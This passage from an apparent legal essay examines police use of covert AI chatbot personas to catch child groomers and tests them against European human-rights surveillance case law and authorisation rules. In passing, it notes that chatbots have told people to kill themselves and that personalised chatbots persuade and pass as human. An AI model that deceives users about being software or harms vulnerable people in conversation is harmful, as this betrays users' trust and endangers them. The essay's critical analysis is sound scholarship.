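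Using chatbots can also make operations last longer. A supervisor who keeps an officer in a chat room for six weeks has to justify it, since other cases are waiting. A chatbot doesn't take an officer away from those cases, and it can reply at any hour for a year. Unless a rule sets an end date, the operation may continue until the contract runs out.

People also often fail to notice that they are talking to software. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36 per cent when they did not. The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture, similar to Jason. A target who talks to Jason for weeks would have more chances to catch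 a mistake than the participants did, but models have improved a good deal since the study.

Personal information can also make a chatbot more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates that were not a tie. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over humans. Overwatch scans social media before its personas make contact, so a persona could start with far more than basic facts. The study does not show that a chatbot could talk someone into a crime, which is very different from changing their mind about a debate topic. But it does give defence lawyers arguing entrapment a reason to ask what information the software had about their client.

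Using chatbots at scale also produces more errors. If fifty personas each send 200 messages a day, a dangerous reply that occurs once in 10,000 messages would occur about once a day. Criminal Legal News raises the possibility that a persona might tell a suspect or a victim to kill themselves, as other chatbots have done. Detectives can make terrible mistakes too, but a detective who reads that a child is being beaten at home can phone someone that evening. If the child tells Maya, the message may go unread until someone checks the database.

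Automation spares officers from spending months in conversation with people who abuse children. It could also help defendants, because software can save every message and every instruction that shaped it, a fuller record than an officer's notebook. But this helps them only if the record is complete and the police admit that it exists. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's logs carry digital signatures that would reveal tampering, and whether detectives could leave messages out. It also warns that police might present a chatbot as a confidential informant, citing a Florida department that hid its use of a cell-site simulator, a device that locates phones by imitating a mobile phone mast.

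## What safeguards have courts required for secret surveillance?

European governments have long argued that surveillance will fail if outsiders learn about it, as Pinal County's chief deputy argued about the county's chatbots. The European Court of Human Rights accepts only part of that argument. Since 1978, it has let states hide surveillance from its target, provided that someone independent can examine it on the target's behalf.

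### Klass: who checks when the person cannot?

In 1968 West Germany passed a law known as the G 10, after the article of the constitution it restricts. It let the intelligence services open letters and listen to telephone calls to protect the state against imminent dangers. Gerhard Klass and four other German lawyers complained in Strasbourg. They accepted that the state needed such powers, but objected that the authorities did not always have to tell people afterwards that they had been monitored, and that nobody could challenge a surveillance order in the ordinary courts.

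In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from five applicants, although the German government said it had never put any of them under surveillance. The Court reasoned that if people had to prove secret surveillance before they could complain, a state could get around Article 8 simply by not telling them they were being watched.

The Court reluctantly accepted that espionage and terrorism could make secret surveillance necessary. But since the person under surveillance can't object, someone else has to review it. The Court identified three stages at which this can happen: when the authorities order the surveillance, while it runs and after it ends. During the first two, any review must be as secret as the surveillance itself. Once the surveillance is over, the person can go to court, but only if they know about it.

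| Stage | What protected people in Germany |
|---|---|
| When the authorities order it | The head of a service applied in writing, with reasons. There had to be facts pointing to certain serious crimes, and other methods had to be hopeless or much harder. A minister decided, in practice after asking an independent commission |
| While it runs | An order lasted three months at most unless renewed. An official qualified to be a judge passed on only the relevant material and destroyed the rest. The commission could stop any measure, and five members of parliament, including the opposition, received regular reports |
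| After it ends | The authorities told the person once this no longer endangered the purpose. The person could then sue for damages or for the destruction of documents |

No judge took part in the first two stages. The Court thought it desirable in principle for a judge to have this control, but accepted the German substitute because the commission and the parliamentary board were independent of the services and had enough power to control them. It found no violation.

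The Court also declined to set a fixed standard for guarantees against abuse. Whether they are adequate depends on all the circumstances, including how long, how widely and on what grounds the state may watch people, who authorises and supervises the measures, and what remedy exists. Without evidence of abuse, the judges assumed that German officials were applying the law properly, an assumption that looks generous today.

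### Six things the law must contain

Klass gave governments a method but no checklist. The Court assembled one in later telephone-tapping cases, beginning in France in 1990. As the European Court of Human Rights restated it in *Roman Zakharov*, the law must set out at least:

1. the nature of the offences that may lead to interception;
2. the categories of people whose telephones the authorities may tap;
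3. a limit on how long the tapping may last;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must destroy it.

Lawyers often call these the Weber criteria, after *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). Gabriele Weber was a German journalist who investigated subjects such as arms trafficking, and Cesar Saravia took telephone messages for her in Uruguay. They challenged amendments to the G 10 that let Germany's foreign intelligence service search international communications for particular terms instead of tapping a named suspect. The European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible as manifestly ill-founded, so Germany won without a full trial.

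Fifteen years after the Weber decision, the Court acknowledged that it was flawed because it had applied rules made for tapping a suspect to a search through many people's communications, without expressly addressing the difference.

The growing list of safeguards also changed how the Court applies the three-step test under Article 8. In *Klass*, the judges dealt with lawfulness in one short paragraph, since parliament had passed the G 10, and examined the safeguards under necessity. The Court now combines the two questions when someone challenges a whole law, because it has no particular telephone tap to weigh and can only ask what the law would let officials do. A law that lets them tap anybody for any reason is unpredictable and bound to permit unnecessary taps. Proper safeguards address both problems. A state can therefore lose because a safeguard is missing, even if nobody proves that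 the police tapped the wrong person.

### Zakharov: judges on paper

Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor who chaired the St Petersburg branch of a press freedom group, sued three mobile phone companies in 2003 over equipment that gave the security services direct access to every customer's calls. A ministry's Order no. 70 had required the companies to install it. Two Russian courts rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls.

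In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights went through the Russian system part by part.

| Part of the system | What passed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Nearly all the rules were public. Order no. 70 had appeared only in a specialist magazine and a private database, which the Court regretted but did not pursue | Nothing decisive |
| Offences | Clear enough: those with a maximum sentence above three years, though this included pickpocketing | Nothing decisive |
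| People and situations | Tapping people who are not suspects can be justified | The law did not explain who "may have information" about a crime, or what endangered "ecological security" |
| Duration | Six months at a time, renewable only after a fresh examination | Outside criminal proceedings, no duty to stop once the tap was unnecessary |
| Storage and sharing | Clear rules on access, security and use as evidence | Nothing decisive |
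| Destruction | A six-month limit if nobody was charged | Police kept plainly irrelevant material for those six months. After a trial, the judge had unlimited discretion to keep material |
| Authorisation | A court had to approve interception and give reasons | Judges did not check the grounds in practice, and could not properly review urgent taps |
| Supervision | Prosecutors could inspect files and act on breaches | Doubtful independence, limited access and secret reports |
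| Notice and remedies | Nothing that helped someone who was never charged | Nobody had to tell the person, and courts demanded proof of interception |

Russia required a judge to approve surveillance, a stronger rule than West Germany's in 1978, which left the decision to a minister. But Russian police could withhold anything about undercover agents, informers and tactics, so the judge could not always tell whether there were facts behind the suspicion.

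No statute required the judges to check whether the suspicion was reasonable either. The Russian Constitutional Court had in substance recommended this check, but in a type of ruling that lower courts did not explicitly have to follow. Notes by district courts showed that police often sent no supporting material and that judges in those courts never asked for any. They refused a request only if it had a formal defect, such as a missing reference to the offence, or if the law did not allow interception for that offence. Some orders covered every telephone call in the area of a crime.

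The police could also bypass the judge entirely, a problem that more careful judges would not have solved. Order no. 70 gave the police direct access to the network, so they did not have to show the phone company a court order. It also required that the equipment keep no record of interceptions, so prosecutors who later inspected the system could not find those made without a judge's approval.

Zakharov produced two court orders that suggested this risk was more than theoretical. In one, from October 2002, a judge retroactively approved the tapping of several people's phones on dates in 2001. The Russian courts dismissed the orders as irrelevant because they concerned other people, but the European Court of Human Rights treated them as signs of abuse. The government had to show that its supervision worked, but it submitted no inspection reports. The Court unanimously found a violation of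 Article 8.

The Court also explained how one safeguard can support another. It reasoned that judges might have limited vague phrases in Russian law, such as "ecological security", by defining them and checking each request against the definitions. They did not, so the vagueness remained a serious defect.

### Bulk interception and "end-to-end safeguards"

In bulk interception, an intelligence service copies the traffic on chosen communication links without first identifying a suspect, filters it with selectors (search terms such as an email address) and passes what remains to analysts. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), civil liberties organisations challenged the British system between 2013 and 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed American and British surveillance programmes.

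In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court accepted that states may use bulk interception against serious external threats, but held that the six criteria needed adapting. A service looking for unknown threats cannot name the offence or the category of people in advance, and it usually has no particular suspect. The other four criteria remain relevant.

The Court compensated by requiring checks throughout the process. Copying a message that a filter immediately deletes intrudes less than giving it to an analyst to read, so the intrusion grows as the material moves through the system. The authorities must therefore assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be independently supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards. These "end-to-end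 safeguards", as the Court called them, follow the three stages in *Klass* but make an independent check at each one a basic requirement.

The Court then listed eight points that the law must define clearly.

| Point for bulk interception | Relation to the six criteria |
|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising it | Replaces the nature of the offences |
| Circumstances in which the service may intercept an individual's communications | Replaces the categories of people |
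| Procedure for authorisation | Added |
| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Kept, with selection added |
| Precautions when passing material to others | Kept |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on destruction | Combines two criteria |
| Supervision by an independent authority with power to act on breaches | Added |
| Independent review afterwards, with power to act on breaches | Added |

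The three additions were not wholly new, since the Court had already examined authorisation, supervision and remedies in a case against Russia. But they are now on the list, so a government that bases its law on the list can't overlook them.

Britain's safeguards were inadequate at the start of the surveillance process. A minister, who is part of the executive, approved the warrants. Applications did not have to state which types of selectors the service would use, and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The judges praised two other safeguards, an independent commissioner who audited the system and a tribunal open to anyone who suspected interception, but these did not make up for the earlier failings. CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* reports that the judges unanimously found a violation.

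On the same day, the Court decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a complaint by a Stockholm foundation that represents people in cases against the state. The foundation communicated daily about sensitive matters and feared that the Swedish signals intelligence agency was reading its messages. Sweden's safeguards were strong in areas where Britain's were weak, because a special court issued the permits and an inspectorate led by current or former judges supervised the agency's work from beginning to end.

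The Court still ruled against Sweden, by 15 votes to 2. The press release *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), issued by the Court's Registry, lists three defects: no clear rule on destroying material that did not contain personal data, no duty to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners, and no effective review afterwards.

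### Bulgaria, Poland and the rulings of 2025

Bulgaria lost before the Court twice. In 2007 the judges criticised its system because the interior minister, who was directly involved in commissioning surveillance, also supervised it, and because nobody told the people affected. Bulgaria then changed its law, but the lawyer Mihail Ekimdzhiev, who had brought the first case with an association, complained again with another lawyer and two organisations.

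In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights recognised significant improvements in Bulgaria's system but still found a violation. Authorisations on national security grounds could initially last two years, the approval procedure did not work properly in practice, and the new supervisory body was not independent enough. The Court now also requires safeguards equivalent to those for intercepting calls when a state makes telecoms companies store everyone's communications records, such as who called whom and when.

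In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised non-governmental organisations challenged laws that the Polish parliament had passed in 2016. They thought their work made them likely targets, but the authorities would not tell them whether they had been under surveillance. The Court unanimously found three violations of Article 8, according to its press release *Right to respect for private life of applicants...* (2024).

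The first concerned ordinary police surveillance. Polish law required a court's approval but did not require the court to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the person, a flaw much like the one in Russia's system. The rules on scope and duration were also imprecise, lawyers' conversations with clients had too little protection, and the authorities had no duty to tell people they had been watched, even when telling them would do no harm. For these reasons, the Court found that the system "taken as a whole" fell short.

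The second violation concerned a requirement that companies keep every user's communications data for twelve months so that the police and intelligence services could consult it whenever they liked. The judges relied partly on a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice and saw no reason to depart from it, so the two European courts agree on this point.

The third came from an anti-terrorism law that, for the first three months, let the head of the security agency order surveillance of foreigners without asking anyone outside the government. A minister and the Prosecutor General, who was also the Minister of Justice, reviewed the orders.

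In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Article 8 in *Denysyuk and Others v. Ukraine* and *Romanchenko and Kharazishvili v. Georgia*. The Court's Registry cites both for the rule that courts authorising covert surveillance must check for a reasonable suspicion and test whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. In *Manukyan v. Armenia*, also decided in 2025, the security services had gathered information about a man's private life, and he had received serious threats involving its use. The Court held that both the collection and the threats interfered with his private life, and found a violation.

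### Can one strong safeguard make up for a weak one?

The European Court of Human Rights judges a surveillance system as a whole. It ruled against Bulgaria in 2007 but for Britain in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), although neither country had to tell people afterwards that it had tapped their phones. Britain won because anyone who merely suspected a tap could go to an independent tribunal, which had access to secret documents and could order intercepted material destroyed.

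In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights called its method of reviewing surveillance regimes a "global assessment". A state may permit bulk interception on fairly wide grounds if other safeguards compensate for that breadth. The Court also considers how the system works in practice and whether there is evidence of abuse.

This approach can be criticised as unpredictable, since a ministry drafting a law can read every judgment and still not know which combination of safeguards will pass. Judges have even disagreed about the same system. In 2018 seven judges unanimously found no violation in the Swedish case, but three years later the Grand Chamber found one (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The Grand Chamber had revised the criteria in the meantime, which explains part of the change but doesn't make outcomes easier to predict. Similarly, the court accepted the British system in *Kennedy*,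 where ministers signed the warrants, but in 2021 it called ministerial approval a "fundamental" deficiency, though for bulk interception and not for tapping a named person.

Some of the Court's judges have raised related objections. In *Big Brother Watch*, the majority gave weight to a British rule against getting round the law by requesting intelligence from foreign services. In *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues replied that a ban on misuse cannot also be the safeguard against misuse, since someone has to enforce it. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque argued in a separate opinion in the same case that a judge's approval should not be treated as optional just because it may not be enough by itself.

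In *Zakharov*, Judge Dedov doubted whether the Court should review surveillance laws in the abstract. He pointed out that it had approved the German system in 1978 and the British one in 2010, and that major surveillance scandals later broke in both countries. He preferred to examine what the authorities had done to particular people. His examples show that abuse can occur under a sound law. But his alternative would help only people who learn they were watched, and most targets never do.

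The Court has given several reasons for keeping the standard flexible. In *Klass* it left national legislatures some discretion because it did not think its job was to choose the best policy for them. It has also noted that a safeguard may do little by itself. Narrow grounds for surveillance protect nobody unless someone makes sure that officials stay within them, and the Court ruled against Russia's system even though Russian law clearly listed the offences that could justify surveillance. Some safeguards also don't suit every system. A duty to notify means little if a national security exception covers most cases, and a service that intercepts foreign communications may not know where its target lives. The Court thinks a tribunal that anyone can approach may sometimes protect people better than notification.

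These are good reasons for letting states choose different institutions but weaker reasons for letting a state omit a check altogether, and the recent judgments mostly respect that difference. The Court let Germany use a commission instead of a judge, and let Britain use a tribunal instead of notifying people who had been under surveillance. But it still required independent approval of bulk interception in Britain, despite the good tribunal, and an effective review afterwards in Sweden, despite the good approval process. The outcome is less certain for a state that has a check at every stage but mediocre checks at two of them, because the Court has never said how much mediocrity it will tolerate.

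## Does the surveillance case law apply to a covert chatbot?

A government defending Maya would first point out that nobody intercepted the message about the divorce, because the girl in the football chat sent it directly to Maya. If that argument succeeds, the safeguards the European Court of Human Rights has developed since *Klass* may not bind the police, and little would remain beyond the AI Act's undefined "appropriate safeguards".

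The case law gives good grounds for treating Maya's stored messages, and the analysis of them, as secret surveillance, but the conversation itself is much harder to bring under Article 8.

### The risk a drug dealer runs

The government's best precedent is a case about an undercover police officer in a cocaine investigation. In March 1984 German police told the police in Berne that Ludwig Lüdi was looking for 200,000 Swiss francs to buy about 5 kg of cocaine. An investigating judge had his telephone tapped, and an officer calling himself Toni posed as a buyer. They met five times, always at Toni's initiative, and Lüdi promised to sell him 2 kg.

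In *Lüdi v. Switzerland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights had no doubt that tapping Lüdi's telephone interfered with his private life, but it found the tap justified. It held that using Toni, an undercover officer, did not affect his private life at all, because once Lüdi had offered to sell cocaine, he must have known that he was committing a crime and might be dealing with such an officer.

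The Swiss Federal Court had reached the same result on broader grounds. It reasoned that the target of an undercover officer stays free to decide what to do, and that the officer deceives him only about whom he is dealing with. That reasoning would cover Maya almost perfectly, because every child in the chat was free not to write. But the Strasbourg judges relied instead on the risk that a criminal knowingly runs, and limited their ruling to "the present case".

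This helps the police against the man they are looking for, at least from the moment he starts to groom Maya. It doesn't help them against the girl, who ran no such risk by writing about her parents. The boy who boasted about pills is a harder case, because he sounded like a dealer but knew he wasn't one.

*Lüdi* also divided opinion in Strasbourg. The European Commission of Human Rights, a non-EU body that gave a first opinion on complaints until the late 1990s, had voted ten to four that Switzerland violated Article 8. It considered a tap essentially passive, but the words on the tape came out of a relationship that Toni had set up, so it wanted a separate justification for his part. On this view, a chatbot needs more justification than a tap because it helps to produce the conversation it records.

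The Court's Registry still cites *Lüdi* in its guide to Article 8, but writes only that the protection of telephone calls "does not necessarily extend" to undercover agents, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

### How much a conversation reveals

A government that lost on this point could still argue for lighter safeguards by citing *Uzun v. Germany* (2010). German investigators had tracked a suspect for about three months with a GPS receiver in a car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this interfered with his private life, even though he was in public, because the investigators had systematically collected and stored the data. But it held that its strict standards for telephone tapping were "not applicable as such", applied more general principles, and found no violation.

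So the safeguards depend on how deep the intrusion goes. The European Court of Human Rights explained that GPS tracking intrudes less than watching or listening to people, which usually reveals more about their "conduct, opinions or feelings". In a later case, it ranked the interception of communications among the gravest intrusions for the same reason. This reasoning makes it harder for a police force to argue that a chatbot, like a GPS receiver, is different from a telephone tap.

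In what it reveals, Maya is much closer to a telephone tap than to GPS tracking. A GPS log can show that a boy was at the football ground on Saturday, while six weeks of messages to Maya can show whom he is in love with and what he thinks of his father. Maya may reveal even more than a tap, because it can ask questions and a tap picks up only what people happen to say.

### When the police choose the listener

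The Strasbourg court has also dealt with a conversation that the police staged. In September 2000 a man whom the judges call V. told the Russian security service that the businessman Anatoliy Bykov had ordered him to kill a former associate. The police faked the discovery of two bodies and announced the associate's death in the media. V. then visited Bykov's estate wearing a hidden transmitter and told him he had carried out the killing, while an officer outside recorded sixteen minutes of their conversation. Bykov let V. in and chose to talk to him, much as the children chose to write to Maya.

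In *Bykov v. Russia* (2009), nobody disputed that the police had interfered with Bykov's private life. Russia argued that its law required a judge's approval only for intercepting communications by wire or post, and that a radio transmitter used neither. The European Court of Human Rights found the transmitter "virtually identical to telephone tapping" in the nature and degree of the intrusion, so the principles for telephone tapping applied. It held that Russia had violated Article 8 because the police had unlimited discretion and Bykov had hardly any safeguards. The Court was still relying on this ruling in 2024.

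A police force could easily make the same argument about Maya that Russia made in *Bykov*. Many surveillance statutes regulate taps and listening devices but do not mention software that talks. *Bykov* suggests that this omission counts against the police, because a technique that no law regulates has no safeguards.

*Bykov* did not overrule *Lüdi*, and since Russia did not contest the interference, the judges never had to explain how the two cases fit together. The most likely explanation is that V.'s transmitter sent out every word to be recorded, whereas Toni talked to his target and wrote reports. In *Klychkov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights also treated the covert recording of private communications as an interference. Software can't answer a message without having a copy of it, and a police force will want to keep that copy as evidence, so every conversation with Maya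 is in effect recorded.

A fair objection is that Bykov thought his words would vanish, whereas everyone who types in a group chat knows that the other members have a copy. But the children accepted only that other teenagers might keep their messages or pass them round, not that the police would store them in a database, which the case law treats as a separate matter. According to the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, a law-enforcement authority interferes with private life when it stores data about a person's private life. The need for safeguards is greater when it processes those data automatically.

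*Allan v. the United Kingdom* is the most useful case against the claim that people who talk freely have no grounds for complaint. British police suspected Richard Allan of murdering a supermarket manager, and he refused to answer their questions. They put H., a long-standing informer, in Allan's cell and told H. to "push him for what you can". They also placed recording devices in the cell, in the visiting area and on H.

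In *Allan v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that the use of covert recording devices violated Article 8, as the government conceded. It judged the questioning by H., a police informer, separately under the right to a fair trial, so *Allan* does not establish that an informer's questions interfere with private life. Borrowing from the Supreme Court of Canada, the judges considered whether the conversation would have happened in the same way without the authorities' involvement, and whether H. had drawn out the statements. They concluded that H. had in effect interrogated a detained man who was under pressure and had chosen to stay silent.

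Bykov lost on the same point. He was at home with V., his subordinate, and could have sent him away. The children are more like Bykov than Allan, because they can close the app whenever they like. But none of their exchanges with Maya would have happened without the police, and Maya's task is to keep them talking. Their freedom to stop makes it hard to call the conversation coercive, but it doesn't make the conversation private from the police in any sense the children would recognise.

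### What software changes

Maya resembles an undercover officer in some ways and a telephone tap in others.

| | Telephone tap | Undercover officer | Covert chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in the conversation | None | Talks and asks questions | Talks and asks questions |
| Record | Every word | What the officer remembers and reports, unless wired | Every word |
| Reach | The people on one line | A few people at a time | Potentially thousands at a time |
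| People affected | Usually a suspect and their callers | A target and the people nearby | Often mostly people whom nobody suspects |
| Analysis | Someone has to listen or read | The officer's own impressions | Software can sort, score and compare every message |

*Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Sunde and Sunde, 2022) makes this comparison for PrevBOT, a proposed Norwegian police robot, by testing it against Article 8. PrevBOT would enter open chat rooms under a profile such as "Lisa12", wait for others to approach it, estimate their age and gender from their writing, and compare their style with that of known offenders. A police officer would be in charge of it.

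Sunde and Sunde argue that an officer who only reads an open chat room does not interfere with private life, because everyone there can see the messages and knows that profiles may be false, so anyone present could be a police officer. They think the robot is different because it extracts information that people never chose to share. They conclude that the police could use it lawfully under a specific legal framework, provided they immediately discard any data that give no reason to intervene.

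Their point about extraction applies directly to the boy with the pills, who shared a joke, not a prediction about his likely offences. Their point about open chat rooms is convincing for a room full of strangers, less so for thirty football fans who talk every day, and hardly at all for private messages. The argument that "anyone could be the police" also imposes on everyone who goes online a risk that *Lüdi* attached to drug dealing.

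Bulk interception is a poor comparison for Maya, although both involve many people whom nobody suspects. Bulk interception is for finding serious external threats, and its filters discard most messages unread, whereas Maya reads and answers everything the children send it. A product such as Overwatch could do the same in many chats at once. A police force might still welcome the comparison because it would relax the rules on whom the police may target.

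### Long friendships with the state

Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner, moved to Nottingham in 2003 and began a relationship with a man she knew as Mark Stone. He was Mark Kennedy, a married undercover police officer. The sexual relationship ended in 2005, but they stayed close until October 2010, when his real identity came out. She said the discovery had turned her life upside down.

Wilson complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert powers in Britain. The police admitted that Kennedy had breached her rights to private life and free expression and the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (2021), the tribunal also found that his deployment was unnecessary and disproportionate, even apart from the sexual relationship. Its *Remedy Order 24 Jan 2022* (2022) records that the police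 agreed to pay her more than £225,000.

Wilson's barrister asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to judge the British rules on covert sources by the Strasbourg requirements for telephone tapping. The Tribunal doubted whether those requirements suited undercover work, because a warrant for a tap can be more precise and nobody can say in advance exactly whom an undercover officer will meet. It found the rules lawful as they stood at the time, but described undercover operations as "at least as intrusive" as powers with much stricter safeguards. It quoted the police inspectorate, which had found it surprising in 2012 that police needed outside approval to bug a suspected drug dealer's car but not to send in an undercover officer. Britain has since tightened its rules.

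The two findings are compatible because undercover work may need different rules from telephone tapping without needing weaker ones. That seems a sensible starting point for chatbots too, but there is less reason to accept vaguer rules for software. Kennedy improvised for years among people nobody had listed in advance, whereas a police force can decide before Maya sends its first message which accounts the chatbot may answer, which subjects it must avoid and on what date it will stop.

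*Wilson* is a limited precedent. It is a British decision, and the police conceded the interference, so the judges did not have to decide whether a friendship with an undercover officer would have counted as one. The finding of inhuman or degrading treatment depended on the sexual relationship, and nothing suggests that six weeks of joking about homework would come close to that threshold.

Emotional dependence is the part of the case that could carry over to a chatbot. The police accepted that the length of the deployment and the amount of information Kennedy gathered had made the intrusion worse. Their files recorded that Wilson's trust in him had given him access to other activists. A lonely teenager might come to trust Maya in the same way, perhaps faster, since Maya never gets bored. A human officer who noticed that trust forming could at least feel uneasy and tell a supervisor.

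Research on the people Kennedy and his colleagues targeted supports a wider view of the harm. *Being watched* (Loftus, 2024) draws on their testimony about the human costs of such personal surveillance. The University of Oxford (2025) reports a discussion of undercover policing that covered damage to people's sense of self, their relationships and their trust in the police and the state. Part of it concerned interviews with eight environmental activists. This group is small, and human officers, not chatbots, deceived them. People who learn that a friend was software might be less hurt because no stranger was sharing their life, or more hurt because there was never a person behind the friendship.

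### Is it a harm not to know that you are talking to software?

Maya deceives people in one way that an undercover officer does not, by posing as a human. To see whether this matters by itself, suppose that Maya chats with a boy about football for ten minutes, keeps no copy, passes nothing on and never writes to him again. This case involves deception but no surveillance.

The deception is arguably a harm. Private life includes developing relationships with other human beings, as Sunde and Sunde note, and the boy believes he is doing that. People also treat attention as a sign that somebody cares, because paying attention takes time. Maya's attention takes almost no human time, so a child who feels valued by it is mistaken. The EU's legislature evidently thought the deception worth preventing, since the duty to disclose a chatbot applies even to one that keeps no record of what people write.

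The argument against applying the case law is that the boy has lost very little. He was free to stop, he still has his friends, and he had a pleasant chat about football. A statutory right to know is not the same as a human right, and the AI Act itself lets the police withhold the information. Article 8 applies only above a minimum level of intensity, and a harmless ten-minute chat would probably fall below it.

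After six weeks of nightly messages, deception probably would not be the only harm. It would also have helped to cause the others, because some children would never have confided in something they knew to be a police program. A court is therefore more likely to treat the deception as making an intrusion worse, and harder to justify as proportionate, than as a breach in its own right.

### What the courts have not decided

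The Council of Europe applies the standards for secret surveillance to surveillance that uses AI, reasoning that AI increases its scope, speed and scale. Its examples include facial recognition and behaviour tracking, but not chatbots. The European Court of Human Rights Registry's list of measures that the judges have treated as interferences, last updated on 31 August 2025, includes recording devices in a cell and GPS tracking, but no undercover officer's conversation and no chatbot. The list does not cover later judgments or rulings by national courts, so there may be a more recent decision on the point.

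Even if a court accepted the whole comparison, the surveillance cases contain no rules on what the state may say, because a telephone tap only intercepts what others say. A police force could learn from them how long to keep the girl's messages, but not whether Maya may ask her about the divorce or what it should do if she writes that she wants to run away from home. The British code of practice on covert sources, which the Tribunal examined in *Wilson*, at least required authorities to consider the foreseeable consequences for other people of the tasks they set. For a chatbot, that would have to include the consequences of its replies.

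## Who should authorise and supervise a covert AI operation?

If a police force alone decides whether to send the chatbot Maya into the football chat, the people who want the evidence also decide whether they may collect it. European judges have often dealt with this conflict of interest in cases about telephone taps and phone records, and most of their answers would work for a chatbot. But a force would look for the procedure in undercover policing statutes, which legislatures wrote for human agents.

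### Who may approve the operation

The European Court of Human Rights allows a non-judicial body to approve secret surveillance if it is sufficiently independent of the executive, but the Court has become stricter about such substitutes for a judge. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two staff members of a watchdog organisation challenged a law that let Hungary's justice minister approve secret surveillance by the anti-terrorism police. The government argued that a minister was better placed than a judge to do this. The Court thought that might be true operationally, but not for deciding whether surveillance is strictly necessary. It described the minister's supervision as "eminently political" and found a violation of Article 8. In the Court's view, an independent reviewer, usually a specialist judge, should have this control, and any other arrangement needs close scrutiny.

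The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) that public prosecutors who direct criminal investigations cannot authorise access to records that show whom people call and where they are. In many countries, prosecutors are the obvious alternative to a judge because they already direct these investigations. The case came from Estonia, where the prosecutor's office could give investigators access to such records. The court held that the reviewer must be a third party with no role in the investigation and a neutral attitude to both sides. Estonian prosecutors did not qualify, even though the law required them to act independently and examine evidence in the suspect's favour, because their office would later argue the case against the suspect.

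The reasoning in *Prokuratuur* depends more on the reviewer's position than on the kind of data, although a government could argue that the judgment has no bearing on Maya because it covers only data held by telecoms companies. A prosecutor who hopes to convict the man in the football chat has the same interest in a transcript as in a list of phone calls, and the transcript reveals more.

The two courts differ on whether later review by a judge can replace prior approval. In *Szabó and Vissy*, the Strasbourg court wrote that prior approval is not an absolute requirement, because extensive review by judges afterwards may make up for its absence. It has made an exception for surveillance of the media, since no later review can restore the confidentiality of a journalist's source. The EU's court is stricter in general and requires independent review before access, except in urgent cases, because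 a later review cannot prevent excessive access.

The argument about journalists' sources also applies well to Maya's case. A court that disapproves of the operation in August can order the police to delete the messages, but it can't undo the six weeks in which a girl confided in a police program. That is a strong reason to require independent approval before the first message.

### What the approver has to check

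In *Roman Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the approving body must be able to check whether facts point to a particular person and whether less restrictive means would do. The Hungarian judgment added a "strict necessity" test, which requires secret surveillance to be strictly necessary both to safeguard democratic institutions and to obtain vital intelligence in the individual operation. The second requirement is the useful one here. Hungarian officials had to give reasons for each request, but no rule required them to submit supporting material, so nobody could test those reasons.

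In Maya's case, a judge would first want to see what made the police suspect an adult in this chat. The judge would then ask why the police need to talk to anyone, when they might identify the man from the platform's account records. If they do need a decoy, the judge would have to ask why it should be software rather than an officer, a question that does not arise with a telephone tap. The police could reasonably answer that they have no officer who can pass for fourteen. The judge should worry if they answer that the software can talk to everyone, because the saving in staff time then comes from reaching more children.

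In *Prokuratuur*, the EU's Court of Justice noted that a reviewer has to decide before anyone has seen the data. The reviewer must therefore judge how serious the intrusion is from the risk that this kind of data generally carries, whether or not the result turns out to be sensitive. Private messages from lonely teenagers carry a high risk, so the police could not defend a careless request by pointing out later that the teenagers had only discussed homework.

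The order must identify a specific person or a single set of premises by name, address, telephone number or similar details. The law must also make clear when an order expires, on what conditions the authorities may renew it, and when they must cancel it. Hungary's orders lasted 90 days and could be renewed for another 90, but the statute did not make clear whether this could happen more than once, which the Court regarded as open to abuse. Clear limits on renewal matter even more for a chatbot that costs almost nothing to keep running, since nobody has a practical reason to let the order lapse.

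### Undercover law assumes a human being

British law has this gap because Part II of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines a covert human intelligence source as "a person" who establishes or maintains a relationship with somebody for a covert purpose, such as getting information. An authority uses a source by inducing, asking or assisting a person to do this, and section 29 lets designated officials approve that use.

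Maya is not a person, so a lawyer would have to identify a person who has the "personal or other relationship" with the people Maya talks to. The best candidate is the detective who runs Maya, on the theory that the software is only a tool, like a telephone. This theory works if the detective reads the messages and steers the conversation. It becomes strained with fifty personas and a thousand conversations, because the detective would then have a relationship with a thousand people whose names the detective may never have seen.

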